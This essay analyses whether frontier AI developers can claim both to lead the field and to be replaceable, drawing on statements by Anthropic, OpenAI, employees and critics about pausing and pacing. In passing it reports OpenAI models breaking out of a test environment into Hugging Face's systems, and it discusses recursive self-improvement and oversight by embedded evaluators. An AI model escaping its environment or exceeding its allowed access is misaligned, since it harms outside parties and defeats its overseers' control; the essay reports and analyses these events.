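# Can an AI developer lead the field and also be replaceable?

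## What are the two claims, and why do they seem to conflict?

Frontier AI developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Several of them say they are at or near the front of the field, which is a leadership claim. They also say that stopping alone would change little because rivals would continue the same work, which is a replaceability claim. Developers use both claims to explain why they keep building systems they themselves describe as dangerous. At first, the two claims seem to conflict.

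### Who the developers are

The main American developers in December 2026 are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok), which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), Google and the other four joined a White House meeting on AI safety in September, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Chinese developers compete with the American ones, often through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described those models as closing the gap.

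"Frontier" also has a legal meaning. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, whether or not it releases it. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold doesn't rise as the field advances, so a company that crossed it once would remain a frontier developer under the law even if its models fell years behind.

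Both claims depend on a moving frontier, which is the highest level of capability any developer has reached. Its position depends on whether one counts models that developers have built but not released. The leader is the developer whose best model is ahead of all others on a stated measure at a stated date. Its lead is the number of months the next developer needs to reach the leader's current level.

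Faster progress shortens a developer's lead in time even when the gap in ability stays the same. The evaluation group METR rates models by the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the doubling time of that length at roughly four months, down from seven. Suppose the leader's model manages 16-hour tasks and the next developer's manages 8-hour tasks. The gap is one doubling, so the lead is about four months, provided the second developer keeps to the trend. For other gaps, the lead is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two task lengths. At the older pace, the same one-doubling gap would have been a lead of seven months.

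### Stopping, pausing and pacing

People who argue about slowing AI often mean different things by it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) uses "capability restraint" as an umbrella term for the ability to steer and hold back capability development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

In a unilateral pause, one developer stops or slows its capability work without a matching commitment from rivals. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes what one could look like. The company announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and possibly its small-scale capability research too. It defines the pause around its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Its staff move to products and to alignment, the work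 of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Irving also allows for a conditional pause, in which the company resumes training if nobody else pauses.

Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had attacked a much more drastic proposal that he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under Alexander's definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, and there is no plan for what happens if it does. The claim that a unilateral pause would change little could therefore be true of a short break in large training runs but false of a company leaving the field for good, so anyone making it has to say which they mean.

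Pacing, a milder proposal, means deliberately slowing capability gains while development continues. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the term prominent in September 2026. In his account, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), training and technical progress continue, but companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. The word had already appeared in a July statement by 1,224 employees of frontier developers, who asked the US government to support tools for pacing the field. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thought the word was one reason so many people signed, because it let them avoid "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown". Amodei distinguishes pacing from pausing. He wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and in the same essay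 urged the field to slow down.

### The apparent conflict

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* (2026) noted that Anthropic had called for a slowdown "in a race in which it remains a front-runner". Other developers that make both claims are in the same awkward position.

A developer that is ahead has something nobody else has yet. If it stopped, the world would have to wait for somebody else to catch up, so its stopping should matter. If its stopping would not matter, somebody else must be able to do the same work at about the same time, and then it is unclear in what sense the developer is ahead. Amodei concedes a closely related difficulty in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that a leading company can pull its rivals' safety standards up more forcefully, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, the field ought to slow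 down at least somewhat when a leader stops.

Some statements that sound like replaceability claims are about the pressure on developers not to slow down alone. Axios reported a growing consensus that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone", and compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here, slowing together may be safer for everyone, but a developer that slows alone risks losing to the rest. The employees' statement also describes "intense competitive pressure" against slowing unilaterally. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the leading AI startups could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but list pressures against doing so: competition, a White House that does not want to lose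 its edge over China, and planned stock market listings.

Those points concern what the developer would lose by holding back, while a replaceability claim concerns how its restraint would affect everyone else. The first doesn't determine the second, since a company that stopped might lose most of its customers and still delay the frontier by a year. Writers at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, say that a single lab pausing "would accomplish little". That is a claim about effects, so it needs evidence about what rivals would do.

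### With the shop and without it

That kind of evidence requires counterfactual reasoning, which compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a bakery closes. If a similar bakery two doors down has spare oven capacity, the street has bread the next morning. But if there is no other bakery and a new one takes three months to open, the street has no bread until then. The effect of the closure depends on whether another bakery can replace the one that closed, even if that bakery and its sales were identical in both cases.

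For AI, the relevant measure is the counterfactual delay, which is how much later a capability would first be built by anyone if one developer stopped working on it or had never started. Unreleased models count because a capability exists once somebody has built it. A developer's lead describes the current race, while the delay compares that race with an unobservable one without that developer's work.

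Asking what would happen if a developer stopped now is also different from asking what would have happened if it had never started, and evidence about one does not settle the other. A bakery that closes today leaves behind recipes, trained bakers and customers who are used to good bread. If it had never opened, a nearby bakery might never have opened either, or might have opened sooner to fill the gap. Developers use both comparisons. Anthropic's remarks on a unilateral pause are about stopping now, while Amodei's case for having founded the company is that it could lower the overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

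### Four senses of being ahead

In the most familiar sense, leading the field means having the best released model. Outsiders can check this claim by testing the models, but the answer depends on the test, and a test can no longer rank the top models once they all score near the maximum. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, went from the low single digits to saturation in two years. METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview worked for "at least" 16 hours, because the model was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

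A developer may instead lead by having the best internal model, which outsiders know about largely through what companies choose to disclose. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its then unreleased Mythos model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the other was a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI said it had never meant to release. A ranking of public models would have missed the prototype. Internal models also affect who will be ahead next year, because developers use them to build their successors. By May 2026 Claude was writing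 more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

A third kind of leadership is commercial, meaning the largest revenue or user base. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls Anthropic the company "currently winning that AI race" and offers mostly commercial evidence, namely a planned stock market listing and two profitable quarters in a row. This kind of lead can change hands quickly. The Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology), in *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停* (2026), cites tracking data in which OpenAI had about three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and Anthropic passed it in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue pays for chips and staff, but the company with the most revenue may not have the most capable model or the most users.

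Influence on safety practice is the hardest of the four to measure. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a developer adopts a good practice and rivals copy it so as not to lose out. The main example is recruitment. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few people do this, Amodei writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of Anthropic's own influence, and confirming it would require evidence from the rivals. Amodei adds that the mechanism still works, though less strongly, for a company that is not the leader, so a developer could lead on safety practice while trailing on capability.

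### Four versions of being replaceable

The strongest version of the replaceability claim is that a pause by the developer would change nothing, though few people defend it in those words. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* describes the argument in order to reject it. It says that "if we don't do it, someone else will", so the developer loses its place at the front and "nothing else changes". The commenter's counterexample is Mythos, which showed that a developer's actions can affect politics as well as technology. Axios also credits the Mythos disclosure with pushing the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. The strongest version is true only if a pause would not affect governments, rival developers or the date on which each capability arrives. The commenter still grants that it is far from clear a pause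 would achieve anything.

A weaker version says that the same capability would arrive a little later without the developer. How much that delay matters depends on what people could do with the time. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had, but that an extra year or two now, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. That estimate assumes developers slow down together, but it still means that a delay of a few months can be trivial at one date and serious at another.

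In another version, only the name of the leader changes. Anthropic comes closest to this when it writes that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation the company wants. That sentence doesn't specify whether the frontier would slow down. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its paraphrase, that a lone pause shifts the frontier "rather than slowing it". If the leader is four months ahead when it stops, a rival takes first place after four months, but nobody advances the frontier until then.

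In the last version, a less careful developer takes over and the outcome is worse. Amodei warns in his September essay that not building AI may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and Anthropic warns in its June paper that a slowdown "could leave everyone less safe" if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. On this view, the developer's absence would matter a good deal, because another developer could supply the capability but not the same care in building it.

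The same belief lies behind the strategy that Alexander wants to keep open. As Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), careful companies widen their lead, pause when AI is about to become truly dangerous, spend the time on safety, and release their model just before the others catch up. Buterin objects that this is much the same as openly nationalist calls to win the race. Both start from the belief that "we are the good guys", and the rivals may have equally good reasons to believe the same of themselves.

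## What have AI executives said when making both claims?

Anthropic openly holds the belief that Buterin criticizes. A short version appears in Claude's Constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. Lansing (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*. In that passage, Anthropic acknowledges that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history and calls building it anyway "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", the company would rather have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than developers who care less about safety.

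That sentence contains mild forms of both claims. "At the frontier" places Anthropic among the leading developers, but not necessarily first. "Coming regardless" follows an "if" and refers to powerful AI in general, with no date. Someone could accept it and still think powerful AI would come two years later without Anthropic. The bet makes sense only if a less careful developer would take the company's place, so it depends on the last of the four versions of replaceability.

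Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, was blunter about rivals in February 2026. He told Time that commitments binding only Anthropic made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". His remark about their speed supports a claim that Anthropic is replaceable, but it doesn't establish who was in front, because a leading company could say the same of the companies behind it.

### The June 2026 paper

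Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote *When AI builds itself* for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic. The paper is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor, and it discusses pausing only near the end. Anthropic never writes there that it leads the field, so readers have to infer it from the wording.

Anthropic implies that it is at or near the frontier when it says it expects that it would slow down or pause if "other developers at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. Its sentence already quoted about a pause by one lab more strongly suggests that it sees itself as the leader. Anthropic wrote that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is", which is true only if the lab that pauses is the front-runner. Anthropic didn't name itself in that sentence, but a reader wondering whether Anthropic should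 pause will naturally take it to be the lab in question.

Much of the paper reports how much Claude speeds up Anthropic's own work, and these figures can look like evidence of a lead. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

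All these figures compare Anthropic with its own past, or Claude with people. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have made similar gains, so the figures are evidence of Anthropic's speed but only weak evidence of where it ranks among AI developers.

They also bear on whether a developer is replaceable, and they support both answers. Anthropic argues that breakthrough ideas come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, large-scale research progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources". The paper includes an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured results on a scale from the weak supervisor's performance to that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people covered about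 23% of that distance in a week, while the agents covered 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

If research depends mainly on tools and resources, a developer's researchers are easier to replace, and any developer with comparable models and enough chips could take over the work of one that stopped. But the most important tools are now the models themselves, so the developer with the best internal model has the best tools, which could make its lead harder to close.

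Anthropic calls a unilateral pause "achievable immediately" but thinks it "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one. That wording, which is more careful than some summaries of it, implies that pausing alone would still accomplish something. The coordinated pause in the comparison is very demanding. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thinks cheating would be tempting, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Its precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, but it notes that such arms-control regimes took decades to build and that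 AI developers don't have decades.

Anthropic's offer to join such a pause is a conditional forecast. The company wrote "we expect that we would" slow down or pause if verification systems existed and the others did the same. Those systems did not exist in June, so the offer committed Anthropic to nothing then. Quartz (2026), reporting on the paper, quoted a remark to CNN that made the same point: "I don't have a brake pedal". By Anthropic's own account, a single developer could stop at once, so the remark is true only of slowing the whole field, which nobody can do.

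### The employees' statement and OpenAI

Employees of several AI developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026, and Mowshowitz reprinted it. It opens with the hope that AI could bring about a dramatically better future and a warning that nothing guarantees this. The signers then write, "The world's leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research." Many of them work at those companies, so they are calling their own employers leaders, without ranking them.

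The signers then ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The phrase "automated AI development" limits the request to AI that does the work of building AI. Nolan describes the tools as a way to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, so a person could sign without believing that it already was.

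The signers' phrase about "intense competitive pressure" refers only to the disadvantage a developer would face by slowing down alone. Citing the statement as agreement among insiders that a lone pause is futile adds a claim the signers didn't make.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signers on the day of publication. It had 1,134 entries, of which 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. By August 2 Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 and picked out Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the names. Pachocki's signature puts one of OpenAI's most senior researchers behind the description of the leading companies and behind the worry about slowing alone.

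OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters on Capitol Hill on July 29 that the company itself had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios. Mowshowitz lists OpenAI and Anthropic as endorsers. Altman had also talked with White House officials about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", and thought this was "in everyone's interest".

Altman made neither claim in that remark, since he didn't rank OpenAI against its rivals or predict what would happen if it alone slowed down. The remark fits the prisoner's dilemma, but a company might also want the whole field to slow down so that it can keep its lead or gain time to catch up.

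For Google DeepMind and Meta, the statement is evidence of what some employees think. Their signatures don't commit the companies or show what Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would say about pausing on their own. Axios and Nolan both report signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's AI staff. Neither mentions Elon Musk's xAI, but they don't present their lists as complete, and some of the anonymous signers may work there.

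### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei turned the conditional offer of June into a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

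Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately, without waiting for other developers. Amodei wrote that the second step requires coordination across the industry, and that parts of it need government support because they are legally difficult. Anthropic was thus willing to act alone on inspection, which doesn't require it to slow its research, but wanted other developers to join it in the steps that do. This is consistent with a belief that slowing down alone achieves little. Inspection also makes it easier for developers to slow down together, since the evaluators could supply some of the verification that Anthropic had found missing in June.

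The stated reasons for urgency had grown since then. In June Anthropic wrote of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. The statements differ partly because Amodei used the term for AI's growing contribution to building the next generation, which the June paper had also described. But he also believed progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The other new reason was the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them.

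In the essay, Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The commercial claim is easy to follow, since companies that all slow by the same amount keep their places. The claim about the national lead is harder to follow, because if only companies in democratic countries slow down, developers elsewhere gradually catch up. How long the second step could last would then depend on how far ahead the United States is, unless the third step also succeeds.

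The rival in that argument is a government, not another company. Amodei had made the same point in the summer, in a response to an open letter supporting open-weight models. Willison quotes his warning there about authoritarian governments building models "more powerful than those built by the US". Amodei also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. That request is hard to reconcile with any claim that rivals would carry on just the same without the leader, because a rival that learns from Claude's outputs would have to find another source if Anthropic stopped making better models.

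### The share prospectus

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The cover pages describe Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, so new investors could sell their shares if Anthropic held back but could not outvote the founders. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can choose a majority of the board.

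*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors much of its success depends on building the most capable frontier models. This describes what the company needs, and it could be true of a company in second place. Anthropic added that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures.

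Anthropic may not have been leading the field when it filed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had struggled compared with OpenAI in the third quarter and that the practical quality of its models had suffered for a time, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If OpenAI was ahead by then, a pause by Anthropic in October would not have changed who the front-runner was, and Anthropic's June sentence would no longer have applied to Anthropic itself.

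In his summary of the filing, the critic Mowshowitz drew two further conclusions. The first is that Anthropic will not pace frontier development on its own. It will have embedded evaluators, but it wants all other measures to apply across the industry. The second is that its business plan centers on "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. On this reading, Anthropic was telling investors that its rivals are close and that its own business would suffer if it stopped advancing.

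In the passages that Lansing quotes directly, Anthropic warns that rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". A rule that slowed every developer equally would not change their relative positions. Any relative loss would come from rules that burden Anthropic more than its competitors, or from practices it adopts before they do. Anthropic gives an example of the first when it complains that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than "less transparent competitors". Amodei predicts a race to the top, in which good practice attracts recruits and pushes rivals to follow. The prospectus describes a disadvantage of the same behavior, and both effects could be real.

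A unilateral pause may be "achievable immediately", as Anthropic wrote in June, but the company's contracts would make it even more expensive. Mills reports that some of its computing agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others and endanger its access to computing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, took newer figures from an amended filing in November: $895.4 billion in compute commitments and $17.0 billion in third-quarter revenue. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Mowshowitz put the company's cash at $131 billion, or about 15% of the commitments. Both comparisons may overstate the burden, because revenue has been growing fast and the payments do not all fall due at once. But a developer that stopped making new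 models would still owe the money, and its customers could leave much faster than its contracts expire.

It is debatable how much weight the filing's warnings deserve. Lansing values them because a company must legally tell investors the truth. But companies can get into trouble for leaving out a risk and seldom for including one, so their risk sections grow long. Anthropic's has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. A warning there is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks the danger is. The figures for contracts and revenue are more reliable.

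### Public, investors and legislators

The table lists the statements by date and audience. The last column shows which of the four versions of replaceability from the previous section each statement matches, if any.

| Speaker and date | Main audience | On being ahead | On holding back alone | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude's Constitution | Public | Among "safety-focused labs at the frontier" | Powerful AI may be "coming regardless" | Less careful developer takes over |
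| Kaplan, February 2026 | Public, through Time | No claim in the remark | Competitors are "blazing ahead" | Unspecified |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Public and policymakers | Implied by "front-runner" | "Accomplishes much less" than a joint pause | Only the leader's name changes |
| Employees, July 2026 | US government | Employers are among the world's leading AI companies | Strong pressure against it | Cost to the developer |
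| Altman, July 2026 | Reporters at the Capitol | No claim in the remark | No claim; pacing is in everyone's interest | None |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Public and governments | Commercial advantage and a US lead | Slowing needs coordination | Authoritarian powers take over |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Investors | Success depends on having the best models | Will not pace alone, in Mowshowitz's summary | Cost to the developer |
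| Amodei, November 2026 | Public and legislators | Has given up parts of "our commercial lead" | Authoritarian states must not be first | Authoritarian powers take over |

Anthropic stressed to the public that the world would gain little if one developer paused, and to investors that the company could lose a lot by falling behind. Those claims are compatible. The plan that Mowshowitz found in the prospectus is harder to reconcile with the law that Amodei proposed days later, in November. One of his five principles for legislation was "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". If Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, Anthropic was asking legislators to restrict what it had told investors it must achieve.

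The replaceability claim allows a company to hold both positions. If rivals will automate AI research whatever Anthropic does, the company can defend pursuing the same goal until a law stops everyone. That defense is weaker if Anthropic's own progress helps the whole field automate research sooner, because the company is then adding to the problem it wants the law to solve.

What legislators heard in private is harder to establish. Lansing cites an October Politico report that Anthropic's representatives had been quietly promoting their own bill on Capitol Hill. It would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. A developer could still build such a model and use it internally, so that provision alone would not hold back the frontier if the frontier includes unreleased models. Amodei's speed limits would come closer to doing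 so, because they apply to how companies develop AI. Amodei also dined privately with President Trump in September. They reportedly discussed AI regulation, but neither side has published the details.

Anthropic changed its position on acting alone during the year. In June it offered to slow down if others did. In September it took one step on its own, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators and taken other actions that Amodei described as first steps toward voluntarily following the proposed law. Amodei still thought that stopping development altogether was neither possible nor desirable, for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. After the third reason, Amodei added in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

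That promise, unlike the offer in June, has no condition about rivals. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Its competitors and the authoritarian states would still be there, and on the strongest version of the replaceability claim, its stopping would change nothing. Either Amodei expects stopping to have some effect, or he thinks a company should not build something it believes to be unsafe, whatever others do. In the second case, Anthropic's reason for stopping would not depend on whether it was replaceable.

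## When are the two claims consistent with each other?

A developer can consistently claim to be both the leader and replaceable if its lead is short and it admits that stopping would cause a short delay. Suppose developer A has the best model anywhere, counting unreleased ones, and developer B needs two months to match it. If A stops and B carries on as before, the frontier doesn't advance for two months, and both of A's claims are true. If B needs a year, A can't say that stopping would change nothing. A could still argue that a year makes no difference to safety, but Amodei can't, because he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

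### Which combinations hold up

Whether the two claims are consistent also depends on the sense in which A leads. The table compares the four senses of being ahead with the four versions of being replaceable, assuming that both claims concern the same date. "Only the leader's name changes" is used here in its strict sense, meaning that every capability arrives on time, but from another company.

| The developer has | Nothing would change | A little later | Only the leader's name changes | A less careful developer takes over |
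|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best released model | Contradictory, unless a rival has an equal model ready to release | Consistent if the lead is short | Consistent if a rival's unreleased model is as good | Consistent if the next developer is less careful |
| The best internal model | Contradictory | Consistent if the lead is short | Contradictory | Consistent, after a delay |
| The most revenue or users | Doubtful, because money and customers would move | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent if customers move to a less careful rival |
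| The most influence on safety practice | Contradictory | Consistent, but silent about safety | Contradictory | Consistent |

The two claims are hardest to reconcile when a developer leads by having the best internal model. Nobody else has built anything as good, so losing that developer would cause some delay. The claims are easier to reconcile when the developer has the best released model, since a rival may have an equally good one that it hasn't released. They are easiest to reconcile when the lead is commercial. A company can have the most customers without any technical lead, and its rivals could serve those customers with models they already have. Even then, losing the company would have some effect, because its customers' payments would go to the rivals and help them buy chips.

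The version of replaceability in which a less careful developer takes over is compatible with a lead of any length. But it implies that the developer's absence would matter a great deal, so a company that relies on it can't also say that its presence makes no difference. Anthropic relies on this version in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research.

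A developer's short lead doesn't guarantee that its exit would delay the field only briefly. A rival may be only two months behind because it learns from the leader's methods and outputs, or because it works harder when it has somebody to chase, and it may slow down once the leader is gone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of November 30, 2026, says that from a commercial perspective "competition drives progress". If so, losing a strong competitor should slow the remaining ones at least somewhat, even if they were level with it. Staff and chips moving to those rivals would speed them up, so finding the net delay requires a calculation.

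### The argument from influence

A developer's influence on safety practice is the hardest thing to reconcile with the claim that it is replaceable. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on rivals responding to what Anthropic does. Much of the pressure comes from recruits, who tell the employers they turned down why they preferred Anthropic. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and he compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works through many separate choices that nobody coordinates. Other developers can also adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its published analyses of risk can help society oversee the whole industry.

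A developer that claims its example raises its rivals' standards has to explain why slowing down wouldn't influence them too. A company that slowed down for safety could attract recruits who care about safety, and those recruits could tell its rivals why they chose it.

Amodei sees "a real tension" in the fact that being ahead strengthens the race to the top but also accelerates the field. A fully replaceable company wouldn't face this tension, because its rivals would move at the same speed whoever was in front. Anthropic could then take the lead and gain the extra influence without speeding anyone up. Amodei must therefore think that rivals chase the leader's capabilities as well as copying its safeguards, which rules out the strongest version of replaceability. He could reply that the acceleration can't be undone, because rivals now know what is possible and many of the methods, and will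 keep that knowledge if Anthropic stops. That would explain why stopping now might achieve little, but he would be conceding that Anthropic's earlier work made a difference.

A better reply is that a rival has reason to copy a practice only when it would lose less by adopting the practice than it would lose in recruits, customers and reputation by refusing. Publishing a safety framework requires a company to give up fairly little, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that adopted one after Anthropic published the first in September 2023. A company that gave up frontier training, however, could lose most of its business. Its rivals may also have a reason to keep training, because they could gain its customers.

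Anthropic applies the same distinction to itself. Its policy commits it to a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard, but only if it could do so at "comparable (or lower)" effort or cost, and even then it won't necessarily delay its models. Since Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt a rival's expensive safeguards, it has good reason to doubt that rivals would adopt expensive ones from Anthropic.

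This reply works better for a complete stop than for a modest slowdown. Holding a model back for two extra weeks of testing is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving the race, so rivals might copy it. Companies also accept some large expenses for safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI made that decision after its own accident and after a model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks, so it is weak evidence that rivals would copy each other, but it does suggest that companies can adopt a safety practice even when it is expensive.

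Restraint could also spread without any rival choosing to copy it. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic takes the risks seriously, and could have "galvanized action" on the shared problem. If a pause persuaded a government to restrict every developer, what each rival would lose by following voluntarily would no longer matter.

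Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's September essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), although Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. An endorsement takes almost no effort, so this fits the view that rivals copy what is easy. Their later actions are better evidence of the essay's influence.

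Karpf doubts that voluntary copying would achieve much even when it happens. He notes that governments put supervisors inside banks, whereas outside evaluators at an AI company would either earn far less than its staff and soon apply to join them, or depend on the company's investors. If he is right, rivals might copy the appearance of oversight without the part that restrains them.

Anthropic would face a different difficulty if it succeeded in getting rivals to adopt its safeguards, because the more of them they adopted, the less harm it would do for one of them to take its place. A company can't give full weight both to how much it has improved its competitors and to how reckless they would be without it. It could say that they would slip back once it left. Williams and Freund have a similar worry, that other companies will use Anthropic's February 2026 decision to weaken its pause commitment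 as an excuse to weaken their own. But if a leader's example can lower other companies' standards, it is harder to insist that its restraint could not raise them.

### "You could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, had a simpler objection to the employees' July statement. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) sums up his post as saying that they were asking the government to "stop the very work I am doing". According to the newsletter, critics most often made this objection, that the signers wanted the state to do what they could in theory do themselves.

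Most employees can stop only their own work, and an engineer who resigns is probably easier to replace than a company. The objection is stronger against senior signers, who included Amodei, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. As the newsletter points out, people in such positions could have proposed a date, draft criteria or a coalition.

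Vie McCoy replied that the statement asks government for something the companies can't do alone. The signers wanted tools for slowing the whole field, not just their own employers. Dean Ball compared the request to preparing for a storm that a forecaster gives a 50% chance. Ball's defense fits the July statement, which didn't call for an immediate slowdown. It helps Amodei less after September, when he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly.

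That month, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, turned the objection into a test of OpenAI and Anthropic's sincerity. According to Berkowitz, Sacks effectively dared them to pace the frontier without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they didn't, people would know their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to shape regulation for its own benefit.

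Failing the test wouldn't prove that they were insincere. A fisherman can honestly want a limit on everybody's catch and keep fishing until there is one, because someone else may catch the fish he leaves. But "We can't do it alone" is an incomplete answer to Sacks, because he addressed two leading companies at once, and both slowing down could delay progress at the frontier more than either could alone.

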